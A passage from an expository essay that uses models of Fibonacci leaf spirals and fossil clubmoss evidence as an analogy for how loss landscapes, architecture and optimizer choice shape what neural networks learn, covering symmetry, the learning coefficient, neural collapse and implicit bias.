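But Hofmeister's rule alone isn't enough to produce Fibonacci numbers. When G began high and fell gradually to 0.01, the simulation gave 13 and 21 spirals, with an angle of 137.47° between successive elements. This is very close to the golden angle of 137.5°, which divides a circle in the golden ratio. When G began at 0.3 and fell to the same value, the simulation gave 11 and 18 spirals, which belong to a different series, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18. Only the Fibonacci pattern can change smoothly from large G to small, and plants usually follow that path because G falls as a seedling grows. Atela, Golé and Hotton (2002), in *A Dynamical System for Plant Pattern Formation*, later rigorously analyzed the mathematics of the model and traced the frequency of Fibonacci numbers to the stability of its solutions and the way they branch.

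The drops therefore support the claim that any system that puts new elements in the largest gap, and in which G falls gradually from a high value, will tend to form Fibonacci spirals. They don't identify the mechanism in plants, as Douady and Couder warned. More recent work has found a likely mechanism involving auxin, a plant hormone. Auxin collects where a new organ is forming and drains from the cells nearby, which stops another organ from starting too close.

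### The fossil exception

Living plants seemed to support a universal explanation. *The unified rule of phyllotaxis explaining both spiral and non-spiral arrangements* treats leaf arrangement as a case of convergence among seed plants, ferns, mosses and algae. Some botanists had also inferred that the ancestor of all vascular plants (plants with internal tubes for water and food) probably had leaves arranged in Fibonacci spirals.

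*Asteroxylon mackiei*, which grew about 407 million years ago, is evidence against that inference. It was an early member of the lycopods, the group that includes today's clubmosses. Turner, Humpage and colleagues (2023), in *Leaves and sporangia developed in rare non-Fibonacci spirals in early leafy plants*, counted the spirals in thin sections of its shoot tips and in digital reconstructions of its stems, and found none that were Fibonacci. Some shoots had whorls, or rings of leaves, which gave equal counts such as 5 and 5 or 6 and 6. The others had 4 and 5, 7 and 8, 8 and 9, or 15 and 16. One shoot changed from 7 and 7 at the centre of its tip to 7 and 8 further out.

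This evidence comes from a few specimens of one species, but some living clubmosses have similar patterns. In *Lycopodium clavatum*, fewer than 1% of spirals are Fibonacci. Turner and colleagues conclude that other arrangements probably came first in lycopods. Lycopod leaves evolved separately from those of ferns and seed plants, so Fibonacci spirals may also have evolved separately in the two groups. Comparisons of living species alone had suggested that both groups inherited the spirals from a common ancestor.

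The fossil does not refute the explanation based on the drops. In *Fibonacci or quasi-symmetric phyllotaxis. Part I*, Golé, Dumais and Douady (2016) modelled new organs as disks stacked on a cylinder, each in the lowest free place. A zigzag line through the centres of the newest disks might have five upward steps and three downward ones. The five upward steps together rise as far as the three downward steps fall, so the upward steps are flatter. If the disks slowly become smaller, the next five settle on these flatter steps, where the free places are lowest. Each new disk replaces one upward step with an upward and a downward step. The line then has five upward steps and 3 + 5 = 8 downward ones, which is the next pair in the Fibonacci series.

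If the disks shrink quickly, or the first zigzag is too irregular, the numbers tend to become equal or nearly equal instead. An irregular line with five steps up and three down can become five and five. Maize cobs can have 5 and 6 spirals, the same type of pattern found in *Asteroxylon*. The same rule for placing organs produces these patterns too, under different conditions.

The fossil is therefore evidence against Fibonacci spirals as a necessary feature of leafy plants, but not against the spacing rule. It can't show that *Asteroxylon* followed that rule, because fossils don't preserve how their leaves formed. The leading explanation for the clubmosses' patterns is that their growing tips often fork in two, which alters the size and shape of the tip and restricts where new leaves can form. Such a sudden change could prevent the gradual transitions that Fibonacci spirals need. However,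 Turner and colleagues note that forking and non-Fibonacci spirals don't occur together in some other plants, including palms, so forking is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Selection may have contributed too. *Biophysical optimality of the golden angle in phyllotaxis* argues that the golden angle is common because plants with much worse arrangements did not survive. *Evolutionary origins of Fibonacci phyllotaxis in land plants* models gradual evolution towards that angle, using a plant's ratio of surface area to volume as a measure of its fitness. There is some variation for selection to act on. About 3% of more than a thousand Norway spruce cones had unusual patterns, and individual trees tended to repeat their own anomalies. But clubmosses have survived with few or no Fibonacci spirals, so any advantage the spirals give isn't essential to every plant's survival.

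### Asking about each factor

In both the snail and the leaves, the universal part of the constraint is a conditional statement. If a shell stops growing at a set height, larger whorls mean fewer of them. If organs form in the largest gap while G falls gradually, the spirals will usually be Fibonacci. These statements hold for every lineage, and the one about spirals also holds for magnetic drops. Whether a lineage meets the condition depends on its development, and often on its ancestry.

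It is therefore better to ask whether each causal factor is universal or local than to ask this of the whole trait. Giving each factor a percentage doesn't answer the question. A shell with a height of 24 millimetres and whorls of 4 millimetres has six whorls, and those six can't be divided into some due to the shell's height and others due to the size of the whorls. But one can ask how the number of whorls would change if either measurement changed, and in which lineages that measurement can change.

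Universal and lineage-specific constraints differ in how much their conditions have to include. Even a dish of oil can meet the condition for leaf spirals. One could object that every constraint is partly universal, since the laws of chemistry make seven neck vertebrae very likely given a mammal embryo. But the condition for seven neck vertebrae would have to describe a large part of that embryo, and hardly anything but a mammal could meet it.

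## The loss landscape as the counterpart of physics

Oxygen diffuses by the same law in a fly and a whale, but two networks with different architectures have different loss landscapes. The architecture and the dataset together define the landscape, so changing either one changes it. The landscapes of a network with a million parameters and one with a billion differ even in their number of dimensions.

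*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists even more sources of variation in a network's geometry: its architecture, initialization, optimization, data and scale. Initialization and optimization affect which part of the loss landscape a training run reaches, and therefore the trained network's properties, but they don't change the landscape itself.

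### What networks can share

Two runs with the same architecture and data have the same loss landscape. If only their optimizers differ and they end up with different properties, the cause must be the optimizer or chance. This comparison is the closest match to frogs and salamanders, which lose different toes under the same physics.

The loss landscapes of networks with different architectures can share only general features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes several that recur in very large networks. The landscape is non-convex, meaning it isn't a single bowl. It has many saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, and these seem to obstruct training more often than poor local minima do. Researchers conjecture that the best solutions form large connected regions instead of isolated points.

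Mode connectivity supports that conjecture. Two trained networks can often be connected by a path through the landscape along which the loss rises only a little. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) studied networks for images, speech and language, and found mode connectivity to be more general than expected. The usual theoretical explanations failed, and Yunis looks for a better one in how weights change during training. If that is right, connectivity depends partly on the routes that training takes, not on the landscape alone.

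Data can be common to networks that differ in both architecture and optimizer. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input x by a list of weights and adds up the results. With squared error, the curvature of the loss along a direction u (a list of numbers of length one) is

2 × the average of (u·x)² over the training examples

The inputs alone determine this curvature. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so photographs vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Lavie and colleagues explain that gradient descent in such a model learns most easily in the directions where the data vary most. Deep networks don't follow the formula exactly, but any network trained on photographs receives data with the same uneven variation. A resemblance between networks that comes from their data is more like the resemblance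 between dolphins and tuna, which live in the same water, than like a consequence of physical law.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The loss landscape combines the roles of physics and selection. It measures how well each setting of the parameters performs, and training moves down it much as a population climbs Sewall Wright's adaptive landscape. But its shape also depends on how the parameters combine to make a function, which is closer to the role of development. A property can therefore be common because it lowers the loss, like a streamlined body, or because no setting of the parameters avoids it, like the trade-off between force and distance in a lever. Both come from the geometry of the loss, but only the second resembles a universal constraint.

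People can also redesign the landscape by adding layers, choosing another measure of error or penalising large weights, whereas nobody can change the law of diffusion.

Ancestry matters less for networks than for organisms. Two networks trained from different random seeds inherit nothing from each other, so they are closer to independent observations than two species of mammal. They may still have been trained with almost the same settings, because researchers copy one another. Networks adapted from the same pretrained model do have a common ancestor.

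### Symmetry

Some features of the landscape follow from the way a network is put together. Consider a network with one layer of n hidden units, the intermediate elements between input and output. Each unit i has a list of incoming weights wᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, and all of them apply the same function σ. The output is

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + ... + aₙσ(wₙ·x)

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping all the weights of two units in a hidden layer changes neither the network's function nor its loss. Since n units can be ordered in n! ways, every solution has n! copies in the landscape, provided that no two units are identical. Ten units give 3,628,800 copies, and a hundred give about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. If the network has several hidden layers, the total is the product of the numbers for each layer.

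This symmetry also explains why the landscape is rarely convex. In a convex landscape, the average of several minima is also a minimum. But if we average all n! copies of a solution, every hidden unit has the same weights, so the layer can do no more than one unit could. If one unit isn't enough for the task, the average has a higher loss than the copies, so the landscape can't be convex.

If n hidden units are interchangeable, each solution has n! copies. No dataset or optimizer can remove these copies, but an architecture can, for example by giving each hidden unit a different function. The law is therefore conditional, like the one about larger whorls in a shell of fixed height. It doesn't limit what a network can learn, since the copies all compute the same function, but it does mean that two networks can behave identically and have very different weights.

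### A network with two weights

The copies produced by reordering are separate points, but other symmetries join solutions into a continuous curve. Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If its only training example has input 1 and desired output 1, the loss is

L = (ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. These minima form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all compute the same function.

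To find the shape of the landscape near a minimum, change a by a small amount u and b by a small amount v. The new product is ab + bu + av + uv. Since ab = 1 and uv is tiny, the loss becomes approximately

L ≈ (bu + av)²

A move along the curve has u proportional to a and v proportional to −b, so bu + av is zero and the curvature is zero too. A move straight across the curve has u proportional to b and v proportional to a. The curvature in that direction is

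2(a² + b²)

The valley's curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the two settings give the same answer to every input.

The landscape has no poor local minima. Its slope is 2b(ab − 1) in the direction of a and 2a(ab − 1) in the direction of b, and both are zero only on the curve of minima or at the origin, a = b = 0. The origin is a saddle, because the loss falls if both weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs.

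Large networks have similar curves of equivalent solutions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and output the total unchanged when it is positive. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change the function the network computes.

The geometry doesn't determine where on the curve a run will end. When gradient descent takes very small steps, a² and b² change at the same rate, so their difference keeps its starting value. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight towards zero, gradually removes this difference and leaves a and b about equal in size. Step length also affects where a run ends, because a run with long steps can't settle where the valley curves too sharply.

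### Degeneracy and the learning coefficient

A flat direction like the one along the curve is an example of degeneracy. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures degeneracy by asking how much room there is near a minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. In some cases there is also a factor that depends on the logarithm of ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted λ to the neighbourhood of a single minimum, which is useful because researchers rarely know the best minimum of a whole landscape.

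With two parameters, the volume is an area. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the landscape is a bowl, and the settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁², with w₂ free to take any value between 0 and 1, the landscape is a valley. The low-loss settings form a strip of width 2√ε and length 1, so the area is 2√ε and λ is 1/2. Lau and colleagues give a more degenerate example, w₁²w₂⁴, whose minima lie along both axes.

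| Loss | Low-loss region | λ | Reduction in area when ε falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc | 1 | 100 times |
| w₁² | Strip | 1/2 | 10 times |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | Cross | 1/4 | About 3.2 times |

The two-weight network's loss landscape has a curved valley of minima. λ is 1/2 at every minimum, whereas the curvature depends on the weights and varies from 4 upwards along the valley. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of coordinates alters λ.

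If the data pin down all d parameters of a network, λ is d/2, and any directions the data leave free lower it. One can also read λ as a measure of complexity, because halving a small ε takes λ extra bits to specify the parameters more precisely. According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), if the loss is the potential energy of a system, λ is its specific heat at low temperature, or how quickly its energy rises as it warms.

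The volume law is very general, but the value of λ depends on the model and the data. Suppose a network computes a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) from two inputs that vary independently. If the correct output is x₁, then ab₁ must be 1 and ab₂ must be 0. These two conditions leave one of the three parameters free, so λ is 1. If the correct output is always zero, setting a to zero is enough, whatever b₁ and b₂ are. That is only one condition, so λ falls to 1/2 even though the architecture is the same.

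Small differences in λ can lead to very large differences in volume. Suppose two regions of a landscape both reach the minimum loss, with the same constant c, but λ is 10 in one and 12 in the other. At ε = 0.01, the first has 10,000 times the volume of the second. Someone who picked low-loss parameters at random would almost always pick from the first region. Like many developmental constraints, this would be a strong bias that rules nothing out.

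But training doesn't pick parameters at random. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, treats it as an open question whether this geometry predicts which solution gradient descent selects. Some evidence comes from Lau and colleagues, who estimated λ in trained networks with the formula

λ ≈ (n/ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained parameters)

where n is the number of training examples. To find the average loss nearby, they let the parameters wander a short distance under a noisy version of gradient descent. They did this for ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over into the next) all led to a lower λ and better accuracy on new images. Most runs drove the training loss close to zero, so the loss alone would not have revealed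 the difference.

These runs all had the same landscape, so the settings must have affected which part of it they reached. The experiment shows that low-λ regions are available and that some recipes favour them, but not that training ends there because of their volume. λ may also not be the best way to describe these regions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) argues that near a trained network, any estimate of λ is a function of the curvature plus corrections. Researchers would have to compute both λ and the curvature to find out whether λ adds anything.

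### Neural collapse

The best-known attempt to derive a trait of trained networks from the loss concerns classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into classes. A classifier's last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The final layer has a weight vector for each class and gives the highest score to the class whose weights best match the features.

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports four changes, together called neural collapse, that occurred when training continued after the network had classified nearly every training image correctly. The feature vectors of each class converged towards their mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles from one another. The weight vectors of the final layer lined up with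 the class means, and the network came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

Geometry sets the angle. Suppose that K vectors of length one all have the same cosine c between them. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and a squared length can't be negative, so

c ≥ −1/(K − 1)

At the limit, two classes point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, every pair is about 96° apart. No architecture can spread K vectors of equal length more widely, and reaching the limit takes at least K − 1 dimensions. This bound is as universal as Euler's formula, but it does not explain why a network should reach it.

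The unconstrained features model, a simplified model of the loss, gives a reason for neural collapse. It leaves out the data and all the earlier layers, and treats each training image's feature vector as something training can adjust freely. Images in the same class are then interchangeable, so they end up with the same features. If every class has the same number of images and the loss includes a penalty on large features and weights, the loss is lowest when the classes are spread evenly. Several groups have proved that neural collapse is the best solution in this model, both for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

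The obvious objection is that features in a real network can't take arbitrary positions. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) answers this with a proof about gradient descent on a whole network. The network ends in at least two linear layers, and its first layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, so 50,000 images require at least 50,000 units. Training with weight decay brings successive linear layers into balance, as it does a and b in the two-weight network. Together, this balance and low training error force the features within each class to converge. Even spacing of the classes requires further conditions, such as a near-optimal solution.

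*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) extends the theory to widely used architectures. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds a correction to its input, as does each block in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The classes must again be balanced, and the loss must penalise large weights. As the number of blocks grows, the best solutions approach full collapse. The theorem identifies the lowest points of the landscape but doesn't prove that training finds them.

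### When collapse isn't the best solution

Depth can have the opposite effect in a simpler architecture. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, added a chain of L weight matrices to the unconstrained features model and trained it without weight decay. With one matrix, neural collapse is the only stable outcome. With two matrices and at least six classes, or three matrices and at least four classes, neural collapse is only a local optimum.

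Those solutions squeeze the classes into fewer dimensions. Suppose that every matrix in the chain has the same overall size, and compare the size of the scores that come out. Collapse spreads each matrix's strength over K − 1 directions, while an alternative might use only r. The alternative's scores are larger by a factor of

((K − 1)/r)^(L/2)

With ten classes, four matrices and two directions, this is about 20. The class vectors then lie at the corners of a regular ten-sided polygon, so neighbouring vectors are only 36° apart instead of 96°. But the larger scores more than make up for the smaller angles. Garrod and colleagues prove that, in very deep chains, a polygon is the best of a broad set of symmetrical solutions.

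This result is compatible with the one for ResNets and transformers because the architectures differ. The theorem of Súkeník and colleagues assumes layer normalisation, which fixes the length of every feature vector, so a flatter arrangement can't lower the loss by making the features longer, as it can in a plain chain of matrices. Even whether neural collapse has the lowest loss therefore depends on the architecture.

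Garrod and colleagues also explain that collapse is still common in their model because it remains a local optimum and because, in a wide network, random starting weights push early training towards it. A run can therefore settle into collapse even when the loss is lower elsewhere in the landscape.

### Collapse and the optimizer

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three families of architecture on seven image datasets. They varied the learning rate and kept the best network for each of the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset. But they trained every network on balanced classes with cross-entropy loss, weight decay, and stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The experiments therefore couldn't show whether collapse depended on the optimizer, just as counting more mammals couldn't explain why they have seven neck vertebrae.

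Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, varied the optimizer and the weight decay across about 3,900 runs. They compared Adam, which adjusts the step separately for each weight, with its close relative AdamW. Adam adds the decay to the gradient before calculating the step, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate operation. The table gives results for one network trained on small pictures of clothing, where lower numbers mean stronger collapse.

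| | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the class weight vectors | 0.0002 | 0.34 | 5.33 |
| Spread within classes | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Departure from even spacing | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Mismatch between weights and class means | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

The first row explains a good deal. Evenly spaced vectors around a common centre add up to zero, so full collapse requires the class weight vectors to do the same. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each class is proportional to the probability that the network gives it, minus one if it is the right class. The probabilities add up to one, so these gradients cancel when summed over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore can't change the sum s of the weight vectors. If weight decay has strength μ and the learning rate is η, each step gives

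new s = (1 − ημ) × old s

With η = 0.1 and μ = 0.0005, s halves about every 14,000 steps. Without weight decay, s never shrinks, though it could still become negligible compared with the weights if they kept growing. This is how the simplified models reach collapse without weight decay, but Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of it in runs of practical length.

Optimizers like Adam break the cancellation because they rescale each part of the gradient. In the extreme case, every weight moves by η, and the gradient determines only the direction. If the features have already collapsed, then in each coordinate one class's weight moves one way and the other K − 1 move the opposite way, so their sum changes by η(K − 2) at every step. AdamW-style weight decay removes ημ times the sum, so the two effects balance when the sum is (K − 2)/μ, which isn't zero if there are more than two classes. Adam-style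 decay can reverse the direction of a weight's step once the weight is large enough, and the sum can return to zero if the learning rate falls suitably.

Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing the two kinds of decay while keeping the total constant. As the share of Adam's kind rose, collapse strengthened steadily, but accuracy on new images hardly changed, so collapse wasn't necessary for good performance. An earlier paper, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), had already found settings in which stronger collapse on the training images went with worse results on new ones.

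The main experiments used fairly small image networks, though preliminary tests on transformers largely agreed. The proofs about Adam and AdamW cover only the extreme case with fixed features. Still, the experiments are good evidence that two optimizers can descend the same loss landscape and differ in whether they reach collapse.

Some parts of neural collapse can also occur without others. In AdamW's best run, the features within each class were as tightly clustered as with any optimizer, and the class means were more evenly spaced than with any other. Yet the final layer's weights didn't align with those means, and the sum of the weights had grown during training. The optimizer can therefore affect these parts differently, and each may need its own explanation.

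## What the optimizer and the training settings add

Even on a very simple landscape, the optimizer can determine which solution a run reaches. Take a model that multiplies its two inputs by the weights u and v and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and desired output 5, so the loss is

L = (2u + v − 5)²

The loss is zero everywhere on the line 2u + v = 5, so every point on the line fits the example perfectly. The line forms the level floor of a straight valley in the loss landscape.

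### Three solutions to one equation

The slope of the loss is 4(2u + v − 5) in the direction of u and 2(2u + v − 5) in the direction of v, so it is always twice as steep for u. Suppose both weights start at zero and the steps are small.

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so u grows twice as fast as v and the run reaches the valley floor at (2, 1). An idealized version of Adam uses the slope only to choose each weight's direction and moves both weights by the same amount, so u and v stay equal and the run ends at (5/3, 5/3). Adam itself divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. An optimizer that changes only the weight with the steepest slope would move u alone and end at (5/2, 0).

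The three solutions agree on the training example but not on other inputs. For the input (0, 1), the prediction is simply v.

| Optimizer | Solution | Prediction for (0, 1) | Length √(u² + v²) | Larger weight | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1 | 2.24 | 2 | 3 |
| Equal steps | (5/3, 5/3) | 5/3 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Steepest weight only | (5/2, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

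The last three columns are norms, or ways to measure the size of a list of numbers. Each optimizer finds the solution that is smallest by one of these norms. Gradient descent minimizes the ordinary length (the L2 norm). Moving all weights by equal steps minimizes the largest absolute value (the L∞ norm), and moving only the steepest weight minimizes the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm).

The loss does not penalise large weights, so these preferences, called implicit biases, come from the optimizers. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), researchers widely believe that implicit bias is a key reason why networks generalize, or perform well on examples that were not in their training data. But which bias helps depends on the task. If the second input is irrelevant, for example, only (5/2, 0) of these solutions gives the right prediction for (0, 1).

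The solution also depends on the starting point. From (0, 3), gradient descent ends at (0.8, 3.4), because it moves at right angles to the valley and reaches the nearest point on the floor. When a run starts at zero, the nearest solution is also the smallest. In any linear model with squared error, gradient descent with small enough steps ends at the solution nearest its starting point, however many examples there are. The other two optimizers don't always minimize their norms when there is more than one example.

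### What is proved for classifiers

A classifier usually has no best setting of its weights. Suppose that it gives an example a score s, which is positive if the classification is correct. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is

log(1 + e^(−s))

This falls towards zero as s rises but never reaches it. Once the classifier gets every example right, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge.

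The examples closest to the boundary between the classes determine that direction. Each example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + e^s), where s is its score. An example with a score of 1 pulls about 15 times as hard as one with a score of 4. If the weights double, the scores become 2 and 8, and the ratio rises to about 355. As the weights grow, gradient descent therefore increasingly moves the boundary away from the nearest examples. For a linear classifier, if a flat boundary can separate the classes, the direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest example.

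*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) summarizes theoretical work showing that gradient descent favours small weights under squared error and large margins under logistic loss. In linear networks, it also favours low-rank weight matrices, which use few independent directions.

The results for deep networks are weaker. For ReLU networks without bias terms, there are proofs that gradient descent with very small steps, once it has fitted the data, tends towards a direction that satisfies the necessary conditions for a maximum margin but may not have the largest margin. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found no consensus about which bias stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gives a deep network. Two years later, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* described the theory of why deep networks generalize as limited.

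### Step size and curvature

The length of the steps also restricts where gradient descent can end. Suppose that the parameters are a small distance x from a minimum where the curvature is c. The loss is then about cx²/2 above its minimum and its slope is cx, so one step with learning rate η gives

new x = (1 − ηc) × old x

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηc lies between −1 and 1, which means c < 2/η. If the curvature is greater, each step crosses the minimum and ends further from it than it started. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at a minimum where the curvature exceeds 2/η in even one direction, except by landing on it exactly.

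In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the curvature across the valley is 2(a² + b²), so gradient descent can't settle at minima where

a² + b² > 1/η

With η = 0.1, the limit on a² + b² is 10. Near (1, 1), each step reduces the distance to the minimum by 40%. Near (4, 0.25), where a² + b² is about 16, each step more than doubles that distance. Both pairs of values compute the same function, so excluding one of them doesn't change what the network can learn.

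But a long step can also make some functions unreachable. If the desired output is 6 instead of 1, the minima lie where ab = 6, and a² + b² is at least 12 there. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can't settle at any of these minima, even though the network can represent the function. With a step half as long, it could settle at some of them.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks often train right at this limit, which they called the "edge of stability". When they ran gradient descent on the whole training set at once, the greatest curvature tended to rise to about 2/η and then hover just above it. The loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over longer ones.

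The two-weight network suggests why a run can remain there instead of flying apart. If e is the current error, ab − 1, one step of gradient descent gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − 4η²e²) × old (a² − b²)

While the run bounces across the valley, e isn't zero, so a² and b² move closer together as long as the bounces aren't too large. This takes the run towards the flatter part of the valley, where the bouncing dies down. In a large network, other forces can increase the curvature again.

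The 2/η limit on curvature applies to any architecture and dataset with a smooth loss, but it assumes plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. Adam rescales each weight's step, which changes the curvature that determines stability. Noise from small batches can also push training out of minima whose curvature is well below the limit.

The learning rate may affect other properties much less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, compared runs when they had reached the same training loss instead of after the same number of steps. Most of the differences due to the learning rate then disappeared, which suggests that it had mainly changed how far training had progressed. The differences due to another setting, p, remained. This setting determines how strongly the optimizer evens out the steps of different weights, by dividing each step by

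(average squared gradient)^p

At p = 0 the optimizer resembles gradient descent with momentum, and at p = 1/2 it resembles Adam. In the valley 2u + v = 5, p = 1/4 would lead to about (1.85, 1.31), between the solutions reached by gradient descent and by equal steps. When Zhang and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18, a larger p reduced the loss more on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones. They measured how the error signal spreads over weights and examples, so their results don't conflict with Lau and colleagues' finding that higher learning rates lead to more degenerate solutions.

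### Different kinds of solution

Researchers usually judge optimizers by how fast they reduce the loss. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue for also considering what kind of solution an optimizer finds. They cite work that treats several popular optimizers as gradient descent under different norms, and they think researchers could design optimizers that find solutions with useful properties, even if those optimizers are slower.

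One of their examples is forgetting. A network that learns a second task often gets worse at the first. They attribute part of this to optimizers that adjust each weight separately. If either of two weights could correct an error, gradient descent changes both, overshoots and then has to correct itself, which disturbs what the network has already learned. Shampoo, an optimizer that estimates how a change in one weight alters the gradients of others, should reduce these unnecessary weight changes.

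Pascanu and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Networks with one hidden layer learned three versions of the task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. In each of ten trials, the optimizers SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from the same weights, and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each. Shampoo gave the best average accuracy on all three versions at the end, and the networks it trained had representations that occupied fewer dimensions.

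In another test, a network trained on images of 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on through the digits. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it still recognized some of the earlier digits, and its representations of different digits overlapped less.

These results are good evidence that the optimizer affects forgetting in small networks, and differences in starting weights can't explain them because the networks shared the same ones. But each new task also changes the loss landscape, and training stopped when accuracy on test images was best, not at a common training loss. The experiments therefore isolate the optimizer's effect on one landscape less cleanly than the neural collapse experiments do. Pascanu and colleagues themselves compare their examples to thought experiments.

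Their other example is sparsity, meaning that most weights are close to zero. An existing method, Powerpropagation, writes each weight as a power of another number and trains that number instead. For the valley 2u + v = 5, it might set u = p² and v = q² and train p and q as the new weights. Under gradient descent with small steps, u and v then grow in proportion to their own size, so whichever gets ahead pulls further ahead. By the time v has grown s-fold, u has grown s²-fold. If both start at 0.0001, the run ends near u = 2.49 and v = 0.016, close to (5/2, 0), the solution with the smallest L1 norm.

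Pascanu and colleagues point out that one could change the optimizer instead of the model, by multiplying each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size. In the example, multiplying by the size itself makes u and v follow the same path. They didn't run new experiments on this, but they report that Powerpropagation lets researchers remove many weights with little loss of accuracy. Powerpropagation works much less well with ordinary Adam, as expected, because Adam evens out the differences in step size that the method depends on.

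This equivalence makes it harder to say where a trait comes from. Writing u as p² changes the architecture and its landscape, while rescaling the gradient changes the optimizer. If both changes lead to the same sparse solution by the same path, the sparsity can't be attributed to the architecture or the optimizer alone. As with the shell of *Cerion*, one can only ask what would happen if one factor changed while the others stayed the same.

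### SGD against L-BFGS

In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) more directly compared the solutions found by SGD and L-BFGS. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from recent changes in the gradient, and their version also searches for the best step length at every step. This lets it shorten its steps in a narrow valley, so the 2/η limit for a fixed step doesn't keep it out.

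The researchers trained four kinds of network, each with tens of thousands of parameters, on 50,000 MNIST images. Three classified the digits, and the fourth, an autoencoder, compressed and reconstructed the images. They trained each combination of network and optimizer 75 times from different starting weights and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. They then chose 300 pairs of solutions and looked for a path between each pair along which the loss stayed as low as possible.

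Yu and Morozov compared networks trained with SGD and with L-BFGS. In all three classifiers, but not in the autoencoder, the highest loss on the path between solutions was lower for SGD than for L-BFGS. L-BFGS also reached much lower training losses, and its solutions lay further from their common centre. After long training, the L-BFGS solutions performed worse on new images than the SGD solutions. When Yu and Morozov instead took each run at the point where its test loss was lowest, the two optimizers performed about equally well, but in the classifiers the paths between L-BFGS solutions still reached higher losses.

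It isn't clear which part of the optimizer caused this. SGD used batches of 64 images, while L-BFGS used the whole training set, so the difference could come from the noise in small batches rather than L-BFGS's use of curvature. Running L-BFGS on small batches, or gradient descent on the whole set, would help separate the two. The distances from the centre are also hard to interpret, because a classifier's weights keep growing as its loss falls.

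### Sampling instead of training

These comparisons show that optimizers differ, but not how much a network's success depends on having a good one. One could measure this by choosing weights at random, discarding every network that makes a mistake on the training data, and testing the rest on new data. Any success would have to come from the architecture, the data and the distribution of the random weights.

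*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that two variants of SGD find functions with roughly the probabilities that such sampling would give. Mingard and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. They treated two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images.

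There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images as odd or even. If all were equally likely, a million trained networks would almost certainly produce a million different labelings. But in a million runs of SGD, a few tens of labelings accounted for 90% of the results.

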